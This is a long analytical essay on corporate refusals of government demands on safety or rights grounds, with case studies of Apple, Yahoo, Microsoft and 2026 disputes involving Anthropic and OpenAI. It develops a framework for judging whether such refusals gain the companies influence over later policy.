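# When AI labs refuse government demands on safety grounds: who wins, and what happens to their influence over policy

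## Government demands, company refusals and what would count as winning

Governments rely on technology companies for evidence in criminal investigations, for military software and, since 2026, for restraint in releasing powerful AI models. The companies usually do what officials ask, but occasionally one refuses on grounds of safety, rights or ethics. In February 2016 Apple refused a court order to write software that would help the FBI unlock the iPhone of an attacker in San Bernardino, California. In February 2026 the US AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

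People disagree about whether refusing a government demand on safety grounds strengthens or weakens a company's later influence over policy. Some think a company that refuses loses its say in how officials write the rules, and that a more compliant competitor takes its place. Others think a refusal makes the issue public and gives legislators something to act on, which private lobbying seldom does. The dispute now mainly concerns frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because governments both want and fear those models. Much of the argument is confused because people mean different things by a demand, a refusal and a win.

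### Four kinds of demand

An official can seek the same thing from a company in several ways. It is most useful to sort these by what the government can do if the company refuses.

A *compelled demand* comes with a legal order. A company that refuses has to go to court to get the order lifted, or face a penalty for disobeying it. The FBI's demand of Apple rested on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work. Apple objected in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) that the FBI wanted a new version of the iPhone's operating system without several of its security features, that such a tool could open any number of phones once it existed, and that the bureau should have asked Congress for a power of that size. Federal prosecutors told the court that Apple could do the work and that access to one killer's phone would not threaten anyone else's,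 according to ABA Journal's *DOJ says Apple is 'not above the law'*. A compelled demand lets the government point to a judge who has already approved it, but it also gives the company a neutral forum with the power to overrule the government.

A *procurement demand* is a term that a government sets as a customer. A supplier may lawfully decline it, but ordinarily loses the contract. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now also calls itself, instructed its officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it. In the same memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that speed will decide the military AI race, that troops should have the latest models within 30 days of their public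 release, and that a supplier's policy should not limit lawful military work. The underlying democratic argument is that voters can remove a president and courts can restrain one, whereas software vendors are not elected. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell made the point in a post that appears in Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), writing that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

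Anthropic's chief executive accepted much of this. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it may choose contractors that suit it. If the Pentagon had only ended the contract, this would have been an ordinary dispute between a buyer and a seller. But according to Amodei, officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to force the company to remove its safeguards, and to designate it a supply-chain risk. A supply-chain-risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it excludes the product from covered military work.

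State power makes a government's demand different from an ordinary customer's. Like any customer, a government is free to stop buying from a company that refuses its terms. Using its power outside the disputed transaction to punish the company for refusing or for speaking out is *retaliation*. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a government that genuinely fears a supplier will also want that supplier's product out of its systems.

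A *licensing or export order* forbids a company from releasing, selling or sharing a product without permission. An agency issues it, usually without a judge, and it takes effect at once, so the company has to comply before contesting it. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an order requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

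The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate such access. It also acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. An untested order is binding until someone overturns it. The best defence of this rule is that a dangerous model could cause harm before a legal challenge was resolved.

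*Informal pressure* is a request with no legal order behind it. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed. It told customers in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting the release at the government's request and did not want the process to become the "long-term default".

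Formally, a company can refuse a request like this without consequence. But OpenAI received it about two weeks after Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and someone there probably connected the two. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported critics' complaint that an informal system has no published criteria and no appeal. One of those critics, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, spoke of "a backdoor licensing regime". An official could fairly reply that a request is the mildest tool available. President Trump had ordered a framework for voluntary early access to new models only on June 2, and agencies had not yet built it.

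### What counts as a refusal on principle

A company refuses on principle when it declines a government's demand, citing safety, rights or ethics, and loses something by refusing.

First, it has to decline. Anthropic's response to the June export order was sharp, but it was not a refusal. The company wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe AI releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, that this order fell short of that standard, and that it was complying. OpenAI's limited release, with a protest attached, was compliance too. So is a legal appeal that a company makes while it obeys: the company bears the full cost of the order and asks a court to undo it later. (The first known lawsuit over the export order came from one of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada.)

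The reason for a refusal also matters. A *commercial refusal* rests on price, capacity or business risk. A *quiet non-renewal* happens when a company lets a contract run out without comment. The company may well be acting on conscience, but its silence does little for *salience*, the attention that the public and politicians pay to an issue. Google came close to this in June 2018, when it decided to let its contract for Project Maven expire. Maven was a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with AI, and Google's employees had objected to it. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*, the company announced its decision and soon afterwards adopted AI principles that ruled out weapons work. These two steps made the non-renewal a public refusal.

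A company that refuses a government demand may lose a contract, a market or a working relationship, or have to pay a fine. If it gives up none of these, it has only made a statement of values.

The definition does not require pure motives. The Justice Department told the court in 2016 that Apple's refusal seemed to spring from "its concern for its business model and public brand marketing strategy". According to TechRadar's *DOJ*, the prosecutors added that Apple had previously complied with "a significant number of orders" under the same Act. The charge was plausible, since Apple sells its phones partly on privacy. But a company can believe in what it sells, and outsiders have no way to tell that belief from marketing. They can check what the company said at the time and what it stood to lose.

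In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a $10 billion contract to build the Pentagon's cloud-computing system. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its new AI principles, and that parts of the contract required government security certifications it lacked. Firstpost's *Google to no longer bid for $10 billion cloud-computing Pentagon data deal* supports the second reason, reporting that Google had only a provisional certification for "moderate" security while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances. It also reports that Pentagon officials and vendors widely expected Amazon to win, so Google may have given up very little by withdrawing.

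Google also complained that the Pentagon meant to award the whole JEDI contract to a single vendor, and said it would have bid for parts of a divided contract. A sceptic can take this as proof that Google's principles were a convenient excuse, but it also fits a sincere motive, because a divided contract would have let Google take only the parts its principles allowed. Nobody outside the company can know whether Google would still have stayed out with full certification and a fair chance of winning, so JEDI is poor evidence either way on whether companies benefit from principled refusals.

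### Six senses of winning

Suppose that a company does refuse on principle. It can then win or lose in at least six senses, and they need not agree. Take an invented company, Halden, which sells software for reading satellite images. Its largest customer, the interior ministry, wants it to remove a safeguard that stops the software from following named individuals. Halden refuses and publishes its reasons. Three years later the results are these:

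| Sense of winning | What would show it | Halden |
|---|---|---|
| The government drops the demand | Officials withdraw it or stop pursuing it | Yes. The ministry bought the feature from a competitor and lost interest |
| A court sets a precedent | A ruling that protects the next company too | No. The ministry never took the dispute to court |
| The company prospers | Revenue and customers, compared with similar firms | Yes. Insurers and aid agencies more than replaced the ministry's business |
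| Its staff stay | Departures and applications, compared with similar firms | No. Half the government team left for the competitor |
| The public agrees | Polls that put the actual choice to people | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Later policy moves its way | A law, rule or contract standard closer to its position | No. Parliament required every supplier to accept all lawful uses |

Halden's founder can truthfully say that the company won, and the minister that it lost, while the ministry follows whomever it likes with another firm's software. The ministry's ability to do this depends on *replaceability*, how easily the government can get the same thing from another supplier. When replaceability is high, officials can drop a demand without giving up what they wanted. It is just as possible for a company to lose its case, its customer and a fifth of its engineers, and for parliament then to ban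 the practice because the trial had shocked people.

Real disputes are messier than Halden's, partly because a government can drop a demand in return for commitments from the company. The Commerce Department lifted its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the end of June 2026, and techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* gives the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to bring the licence requirement back. How much the company conceded depends on how much of this it would have done anyway, which is not public.

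Anthropic's refusal has so far produced one court ruling for each side. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different rule. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block national security work that the Pentagon considered authorised under its contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ.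 To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

### Influence, and what people mistake for it

Only the last of the six senses of winning is close to influence, and the two are not the same. *Influence* is a change in policy, in the direction the company wanted, that would not have happened without the company's action. Because policy can move in that direction for unrelated reasons, the definition compares what happened with what would have happened if the company had done as officials asked. Nobody can observe that alternative, so every claim of influence is an estimate.

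NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, shows why the effects of a refusal must be estimated carefully. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), President Trump told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with his AI policy. He also wanted contract clauses to prevent any commercial entity from disabling or degrading an AI system those agencies rely on. Anthropic's refusal appears to have partly produced the opposite of what the company wanted, since the order to end contracts came three months after the refusal and fits it closely.

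Hegseth issued the demand for "any lawful use" in a memorandum on January 9, seven weeks before Amodei's public refusal, so the public refusal cannot have caused it. But the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes a dispute that had reportedly gone on for months before the break in late February, and private disagreement may have helped to shape the memorandum.

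In NSPM-11, Trump also barred the national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The ban uses some of the company's vocabulary but does not address Amodei's objection, which was to surveillance that is legal. He wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI makes it possible to assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

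*Access* means that officials and legislators consult the company, which may lead to influence but does not guarantee it. OpenAI had access in June 2026, when it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for releasing future models. It will have had influence if that process differs from what officials would have written on their own. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon four months earlier, yet it ended June with a commitment to work with the government on protocols for its models. That commitment followed an export order that Anthropic had called a misunderstanding. Whether a company refuses or complies predicts access less reliably than both camps tend to assume.

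A company can be popular or right without having influence over policy. People may side with it in a poll and then vote based on food prices. Amodei wrote that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. If such a weapon one day killed the wrong people, he would have been proved right, but the military might still respond by buying a better model without changing any rules. A company can also be influential and mistaken, in which case its refusal has made policy worse.

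### Why influence is hard to measure

Only public standoffs leave much of a record. If a company gives in privately, or objects privately and officials let the matter drop, hardly anyone hears of it. The second outcome may be the most complete success a company can have. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon reportedly asked other AI companies, as well as Anthropic, to allow "all lawful purposes", another wording of the same clause. Several negotiations must have taken place, but the public knows mainly about the one that broke down.

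There have also been only a handful of large standoffs in a decade, and they involve different kinds of demand, different administrations, and products as different as phones and chatbots. They are too few and too varied for statistical analysis, so the remaining option is to trace each dispute closely to establish who asked for what, who answered, and in what order.

Selection is also a problem, because companies choose which demands to fight. Apple told its customers that it complied with valid subpoenas and search warrants, including in the San Bernardino case. It fought one demand out of many. Anthropic refused in February 2026, when the law allowed it to and the obvious consequence was losing a contract. It complied in June, when refusing would have risked criminal penalties. Companies will tend to refuse when they expect to win, when their customers will approve, or when they could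 withstand a loss. Good outcomes after a refusal may therefore owe more to the choice of fight than to the refusal itself.

Officials also choose which disputes to pursue in public. They can risk a public quarrel with a supplier they can replace, but have every reason to settle quietly with one they cannot. Prosecutors can also wait for a case with favourable facts. The San Bernardino attack had killed 14 people and injured 22, and it would be hard to find a case in which the public had more sympathy for the investigators. These choices make refusing look more damaging to companies than it usually is, whereas the companies' own choices make it look more rewarding. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

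### When to judge

The six kinds of result take different amounts of time to judge. It is usually clear within about a year whether the government has dropped its demand. The effects on customers, staff and public opinion show up within a year or two, and after that they are hard to distinguish from the effects of other events. A court's ruling counts once the appeals are over.

Influence over policy has to be judged over a longer period. Five years is a reasonable minimum, because that is long enough for the White House to change hands. Early results in this field have not lasted. President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, and Trump rescinded it in June 2026. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump also rescinded a rule that made AI companies submit safety tests to the government. By June 2026 he was asking the same companies to show officials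 their new models up to 30 days before wider release, so a verdict on safety testing reached in early 2025 would already have needed revising.

Apple's refusal is almost eleven years old and Google's is eight, so both can be judged on every measure. Anthropic's is nine months old as of early December 2026. A first assessment is already possible on the demand, the money, the staff and the polls, but not on the law, because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The five-year mark for judging Anthropic's influence over policy falls in February 2031.

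## Refusing an order that a court can enforce

A company that refuses an enforceable order asks the judge to withdraw it, appeals if that fails, and tries to delay obeying it in the meantime. If the company ignores the order, the judge can hold it in contempt and fine it until it obeys. Someone outside the company decides how the dispute ends. In 2008 judges ruled against Yahoo, in 2016 an outside vendor made Apple's help unnecessary, and in 2018 Congress changed the law at issue in Microsoft's case.

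The outcome depends heavily on whether the company must obey the order while challenging it in court. If the court suspends the order, the company can keep refusing for years and pay only its legal fees. Otherwise, the refusal ends when the company starts to comply, and an appeal mostly affects future orders.

### What the FBI wanted Apple to build

Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, carried out the San Bernardino attack on December 2, 2015, and died in a shoot-out with police the same day. The FBI found an iPhone 5C in a car Farook had used. The phone belonged to his employer, the county health department, which agreed to a search, and the FBI also had a warrant. But Farook had locked it with a numeric passcode, and the phone might destroy the key to its data after ten wrong guesses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016)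 dates the phone's last online backup to October 19, more than six weeks before the attack. The backups indicated that Farook had been in contact with some of the people he later killed.

Apple declined to help voluntarily. On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*, after hearing only from the government. Apple was to give the FBI a way to do three things:

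- get past the auto-erase function;
- enter passcode guesses electronically instead of by hand;
- make guesses without the extra delays that Apple's software inserted between them.

Without these protections, a passcode is easy to guess. Four digits allow 10,000 combinations, and an iPhone of that generation needed about 80 milliseconds to check one, so a computer could try them all in under 14 minutes. Trying every six-digit combination would take less than a day.

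The FBI needed Apple because iPhones accept only system software that carries Apple's cryptographic signature. The order suggested a signed file that would run in the phone's temporary memory and leave Farook's data unchanged. Apple would code the phone's unique identifier into the file so that it worked only on that phone. Apple could do the work on its own premises and give the FBI remote access, and it could use a different method if the government agreed. Pym gave Apple five business days to object that the burden was unreasonable, so Apple contested the order through a procedure that the order itself provided.

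### The two sides' arguments

The government made its case most fully in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government’s Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), filed on March 10. Prosecutors argued that nobody's privacy was at stake, because a neutral judge had found probable cause, the phone's owner had consented, and Farook had accepted searches of the device as a condition of his job. Apple itself estimated that the work might need as few as six of its 100,000 employees for two weeks. Prosecutors said the only obstacle to a lawful search was a barrier that Apple had deliberately built. They argued that courts and elected officials should decide what the police may search, rather than a company through its engineering choices.

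They relied on a 1977 Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. New York Telephone*, in which the justices used the All Writs Act to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded the numbers a suspect dialled. Courts applying that ruling consider how closely the company is connected to the case, how heavy the burden on it would be, and whether its help is necessary.

Apple (2016) answered on March 15 that the telephone company had only operated equipment it already used in its business, whereas Apple would have to create a new product that it considered dangerous. It argued that Congress had considered giving the government this power and had declined, so a judge could not grant it under a statute from 1789. It also argued that an order to write code would violate the First Amendment. Apple answered the charge that it was protecting its marketing by saying that none of its 627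 American advertisements since October 2014 had promoted the iPhone's ability to keep out the police. Prosecutors had stronger evidence in Apple's website, which in 2014 had told customers that the company, unlike its competitors, could not bypass their passcodes.

Both sides were partly right about how far the demand reached. The file would have run on only one phone, but Apple engineer Erik Neuenschwander told the court that adapting it to another phone of the same model would probably take minutes. The FBI's director, James Comey, had told Congress that he would "of course" ask judges for similar help in later cases. Their testimony made it hard to maintain that the case concerned a single iPhone.

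Apple might have had to use the unlocking tool on thousands of phones, but repeated use alone does not make the demand wrong, since police use search warrants constantly. The harder issue was whether Apple could keep the tool secure through that much use. Apple's experts thought it would eventually leak. The government thought a company that could protect its own signing keys could protect the tool too. Apple never built it, so the case did not settle who was right.

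### A contrary ruling in New York

Another magistrate judge, James Orenstein in Brooklyn, was already considering the same statute. Drug agents had seized an iPhone 5s from Jun Feng, who later pleaded guilty to conspiring to sell methamphetamine. The phone ran an older operating system that Apple could unlock without writing new software, as it had done for investigators at least 70 times. The government expected a routine order, but Orenstein asked Apple whether it objected, and Apple eventually said it did.

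Orenstein (2016) ruled against the government on February 29 in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist in the Execution*. The All Writs Act allows orders that are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law", and he held that this excludes a power Congress had considered and not adopted. He also found that all three factors favoured Apple. On burden, he had asked prosecutors whether their theory would let a court force a drug maker that opposes capital punishment to supply drugs for an execution, and they had no good answer. On necessity, he noted that the government had told another judge in the same district that it had technology to get past iPhone passcodes. He took no position on whether the police should have the access they wanted, which he thought legislators should decide.

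The ruling helped Apple in California, because Orenstein had rejected a much lighter demand than the one Pym had granted. But a magistrate judge's decision does not bind other courts. The government appealed on March 7. On April 22 it told the court that someone had supplied the passcode, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist in the Execution*, so the appeal also ended without a ruling on the Act.

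### How the FBI got in without Apple

In California, both sides were due to argue before Pym on March 22. The day before, prosecutors told her that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later, they wrote in the two-page *Government's Status Report* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2016) that the FBI had got into the phone and no longer needed Apple. Pym's order lapsed at the government's request. DW reported that Eileen Decker, the US attorney in charge, said the government had stopped "based solely" on the outside party's help. Apple responded that the case "should never have been brought", according to Courthouse News. The phone contained only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018).

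The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018) explains that the solution arrived so late because two FBI units barely communicated. One helped with ordinary criminal evidence and was responsible for Farook's phone. The other handled classified hacking tools, and its chief believed that a long-standing policy kept those tools out of criminal cases. He began calling vendors only after a managers' meeting on February 11, five days before the court order. He already knew that one vendor had finished almost 90 percent of a method for that model of phone, and he asked it to complete the rest. The vendor demonstrated the method to FBI leaders on March 20.

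The inspector general found that Comey and the prosecutors had told the truth as they knew it, because the FBI could not open the phone at the time they said it couldn't. But the criminal unit had not tried everything before officials swore that only Apple could help. Its chief admitted being frustrated when the vendor succeeded, because the case against Apple could no longer go forward. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, had seen the phone as the "poster child" for the bureau's wider problem with encryption. She feared that the unit chief had kept quiet about a solution to get a ruling, but the inspector general found no evidence that anyone had concealed an existing capability. The FBI disputed part of the account, saying that the vendor had developed the method on its own and come forward unprompted.

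These findings support Apple on the narrow legal point of necessity and suggest that its refusal did little damage to the investigation. Apple had estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). If they had started when Pym signed the order, the FBI could have begun guessing passcodes in the first half of March. It had the data by March 28. The government could not have known in February that the delay would be so short, or that the phone would contain nothing useful.

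### What Congress did about encryption

Comey and Apple had both said that the public and its representatives should settle the matter. In April 2016 Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, published a draft bill called the Compliance with Court Orders Act. It would have required a company that received a court order for data to produce the data in readable form or give whatever technical help was necessary to obtain it. In practice, no company could have obeyed the bill while selling encryption that the company itself could not break, although the draft did not formally prescribe how products should be designed.

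Supporters of the Burr-Feinstein bill argued that a warrant should apply to a phone as it does to a filing cabinet, and that Congress had the authority to say so. Security researchers and technology companies replied that the bill would weaken protection for everyone and that criminals would switch to foreign or free software. Senator Ron Wyden promised to filibuster it, the White House did not endorse it, and Burr and Feinstein never formally introduced it. In December 2016 a bipartisan working group in the House of Representatives concluded that weakening encryption was against the national interest. In 2020 three Republican senators introduced the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, which also failed.

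As of early December 2026, federal law still does not appear to require phone makers to be able to unlock the phones they sell. Under CALEA, a 1994 wiretapping statute, a telecommunications carrier need not decrypt its customers' messages unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key. Orenstein thought this statute also counted against ordering Apple to help. No appeals court seems to have decided whether courts can use the All Writs Act to force a company to write new software. State supreme courts have disagreed about whether the police can make a suspect reveal a passcode, which is a separate question about the right against self-incrimination.

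The government had another chance in January 2020, when Attorney General William Barr publicly pressed Apple to help open two iPhones that belonged to a gunman who had killed three people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. Apple supplied data from its servers but would not build a tool to unlock the phones, and the FBI got into them without the company's help that May. Barr complained bitterly but did not seek an order like Pym's. He may have expected to lose, or he may not have needed an order, since vendors were by then selling phone-cracking tools to police across the country.

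Apple got what it wanted from the FBI. The government dropped its demand and has not revived it in court, though Apple won no binding precedent. There is little sign that Apple lost customers or employees over the dispute, but the most direct evidence about employees is hardly neutral. It is a February 22 email in which chief executive Tim Cook thanked them for their support, and Apple's Fred Sainz sent it to reporters. Opinion polls that year gave different results depending on how the question was worded.

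Apple's policy success was defensive, in that the law did not change. The law already favoured Apple, because the Obama administration had decided in October 2015 not to ask Congress for a decryption law. The refusal may even have provoked the Burr–Feinstein draft. But if Apple had complied, prosecutors could have cited San Bernardino in every later application, without needing a new statute. It is reasonable to credit the refusal with some influence, mostly for keeping a disputed power from becoming routine. This protected Apple only in the United States, and its later dispute with the British government over encrypted backups went very differently.

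### Yahoo's secret refusal

Apple published its refusal within hours. Eight years earlier, Yahoo had been forbidden to tell anyone about its own.

The Protect America Act of 2007 let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence order companies to help with surveillance of people they reasonably believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each target. Starting in November 2007, Yahoo received such orders, called directives, and refused to comply, arguing that they violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. The government took Yahoo to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. On April 25, 2008, the court ruled that the directives were lawful.

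Yahoo's lawyers could not see the ruling until April 29, and even then could not take notes, according to their account in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014). They received a copy on May 5, and the government demanded an answer that same day. Yahoo appealed and asked the court to suspend the order. The government responded by asking for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week.

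A fine like this would have cost Yahoo about $26 million in the first four weeks and about $420 million in the next four. By the end of the twelfth week, the total would have passed $7 billion, more than the company's 2007 revenue. The judge threatened a fine but was less specific about the amount, according to Talking Biz News. The court would not suspend the order, and Yahoo began to comply in May 2008.

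Its refusal had lasted about six months, and the surveillance was already under way during the appeal. On August 22 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review ruled for the government. According to a later summary by the U.S. Department of Justice, the court reasoned that gathering foreign intelligence was a special need that did not require a traditional warrant, and that several layers of safeguards made the surveillance reasonable. The government had a serious case, since Congress had passed the law, a court had examined the program, and the intelligence director had sworn that a delay could do great harm to the country.

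But Yahoo had to argue without seeing much of the evidence. The government gave the judges a classified appendix that it did not show the company, including an earlier ruling on the procedures in dispute. Yahoo's lawyers first saw it in August 2014.

Yahoo did win one point. Both courts rejected the government's argument that the company had no standing, or legal right, to assert its customers' rights. If the government had won on this, hardly anyone could have challenged the directives, because the customers did not know about them. Yahoo's lawyers thought that this alone made the fight worthwhile, and said that Congress then wrote the right to challenge into the FISA Amendments Act of 2008. The law also required the FISA court to approve the procedures for choosing targets, and to make its own finding before the government targeted an American abroad.

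Yahoo's role in securing these safeguards is doubtful, because President Bush signed the Act in July 2008, six weeks before the Court of Review ruled. The case may still have affected the drafting, since officials handling it knew which points had troubled the judges. But members of Congress had criticised the old law since its passage, for reasons unrelated to Yahoo.

### Influence without an audience

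A secret refusal does not draw public attention to the issue. Yahoo's customers could not reward its refusal, most of its employees could not take pride in it, and legislators could not cite it. When the Court of Review published a version of its opinion in January 2009, readers could not tell which company had brought the challenge.

Secrecy also let the government choose who heard about the case. With the court's permission, officials showed documents from it to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over customer data, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. This was a sensible way for the government to avoid arguing the same case repeatedly, but it meant that those companies learned of Yahoo's resistance and its defeat at the same time. A company that contests an order and loses can leave others with less room to refuse than if it had never fought,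 because the legal question is no longer open.

Yahoo's lawyers had expected to wait 25 years for the records to become public. The records came out sooner because Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, leaked documents about the surveillance programs in June 2013. Within days, Yahoo asked the court to publish the case. The government agreed that summer to release the company's name. More than 1,500 pages became public in September 2014, and another batch followed in 2016.

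The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B* records that when Yahoo released the last batch of papers, it said they showed why reforms such as the "special advocate" mattered. The special advocate is an outside lawyer who can argue against the government before the surveillance court, a role Congress provided for in the USA Freedom Act of 2015. Yahoo's experience was a good argument for the reform, but Snowden's leaks had already put it on the agenda. Marc Zwillinger, who had argued Yahoo's case, became one of the first lawyers the court chose for the role. In 2016 he was also on Apple's legal team against the FBI.

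Yahoo did badly on the six measures. The government did not drop its demand, and the main precedent went against the company. Because the case was secret, the public could not take a side for five years, and the refusal could not attract customers or recruits. The ruling on standing was a real gain, and the case may have had a small, late effect on policy. The case is also unusually good evidence that Yahoo was sincere. Elizabeth Banker, the in-house lawyer who ran the case, wrote that Yahoo had acted without expecting any publicity. Yahoo could not easily have had the marketing motive that prosecutors attributed to Apple, because it was forbidden to mention what it was doing.

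### Microsoft and the email in Ireland

Microsoft's dispute with the Justice Department was slower, more public and much less bitter. In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a customer whom investigators suspected of drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account information it held in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin.

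Microsoft argued that the Stored Communications Act of 1986, under which the judge had issued the warrant, did not apply outside the United States. It said American investigators should ask the Irish authorities for help under the treaty between the two governments, just as Americans would expect Irish police to ask before seizing letters in New York. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to resist. After Snowden's leaks, European customers wanted to know whether an American company could keep their data from the American government.

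The government replied that nobody had to go to Ireland, since Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from a computer in the United States and disclose them there. Requesting them through a treaty could take months. Microsoft also stored emails based on the country customers named when they signed up, without checking their answers, so a drug dealer in New York could put his emails beyond the reach of a warrant by claiming to live in Dublin.

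Two judges in New York sided with the government in 2014. Microsoft then agreed to a finding of contempt, because it needed one to appeal, and the government did not seek daily fines during the appeal. This arrangement let the company keep refusing for more than four years, whereas Yahoo had to give in within weeks of losing.

In July 2016 a federal appeals court in New York ruled unanimously for Microsoft. One of the three judges, Gerard Lynch, agreed with the result but wrote that the law was badly out of date and that Congress should revise it. The full court then split four to four on whether to rehear the case, which left the ruling in place. Judges elsewhere declined to follow it in similar disputes with Google. The Supreme Court took up the case, and at arguments in February 2018 Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg asked whether it would be wiser to leave the matter to Congress.

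Congress already had a bill. Members of both parties had introduced the CLOUD Act three weeks before the hearing, with public support from Microsoft, Apple, Google and Facebook. President Trump signed it on March 23, 2018, as part of a large spending bill. The Act has two main parts:

- An American provider that receives a valid order must produce data in its possession or control, wherever in the world it keeps the data.
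- The United States can make agreements with approved foreign governments under which each side's investigators send orders directly to the other's companies. A provider can ask a judge to cancel an American order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and obeying would risk breaking the law of one of these countries.

The Justice Department obtained a new warrant under the Act within days. In April the Supreme Court declared the case moot and set aside the appeals court's ruling, so Microsoft lost its precedent as well. Agreements of this kind with Britain and Australia have since taken effect.

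Who won depends on which of Microsoft's aims one counts. Microsoft had argued in court that an American warrant could not reach a server in Ireland, but under the CLOUD Act it can. The government got essentially everything it had originally demanded. Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, opposed the Act, objecting that it would let foreign police obtain data without an American judge's approval and that Congress had passed it as part of a budget.

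Outside court, however, Microsoft had been asking for new legislation for years. It wanted clear rules, agreements between governments and a way to object when two countries' laws conflict, and it got a version of each. The Justice Department had its own reasons to want a law, since Britain had been pressing for an agreement since before the 2016 ruling. But until Microsoft won its appeal that year, prosecutors could obtain foreign-stored email with an ordinary warrant, so they had little reason to compromise. After the ruling they could no longer do this, at least in the states where it applied, and had more reason to compromise.

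The government never dropped its demand, and the dispute was too technical to attract much public interest or motivate many employees. The dispute's commercial effect is hard to separate from the rapid growth of cloud computing in those years. Microsoft has a better claim to have influenced policy than Apple or Yahoo, because Congress passed a law the company had publicly supported, but to get that law Microsoft accepted the government power it had fought in court for four years.

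## Withdrawing a product rather than complying

A company that rejects a government's demand can sometimes withdraw its product from that country instead of obeying or going to court. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, a club or a state can leave (*exit*) or stay and complain (*voice*). A company facing a government can use voice by lobbying, speaking out or suing, or it can exit by withdrawing a feature, leaving the country or shutting down.

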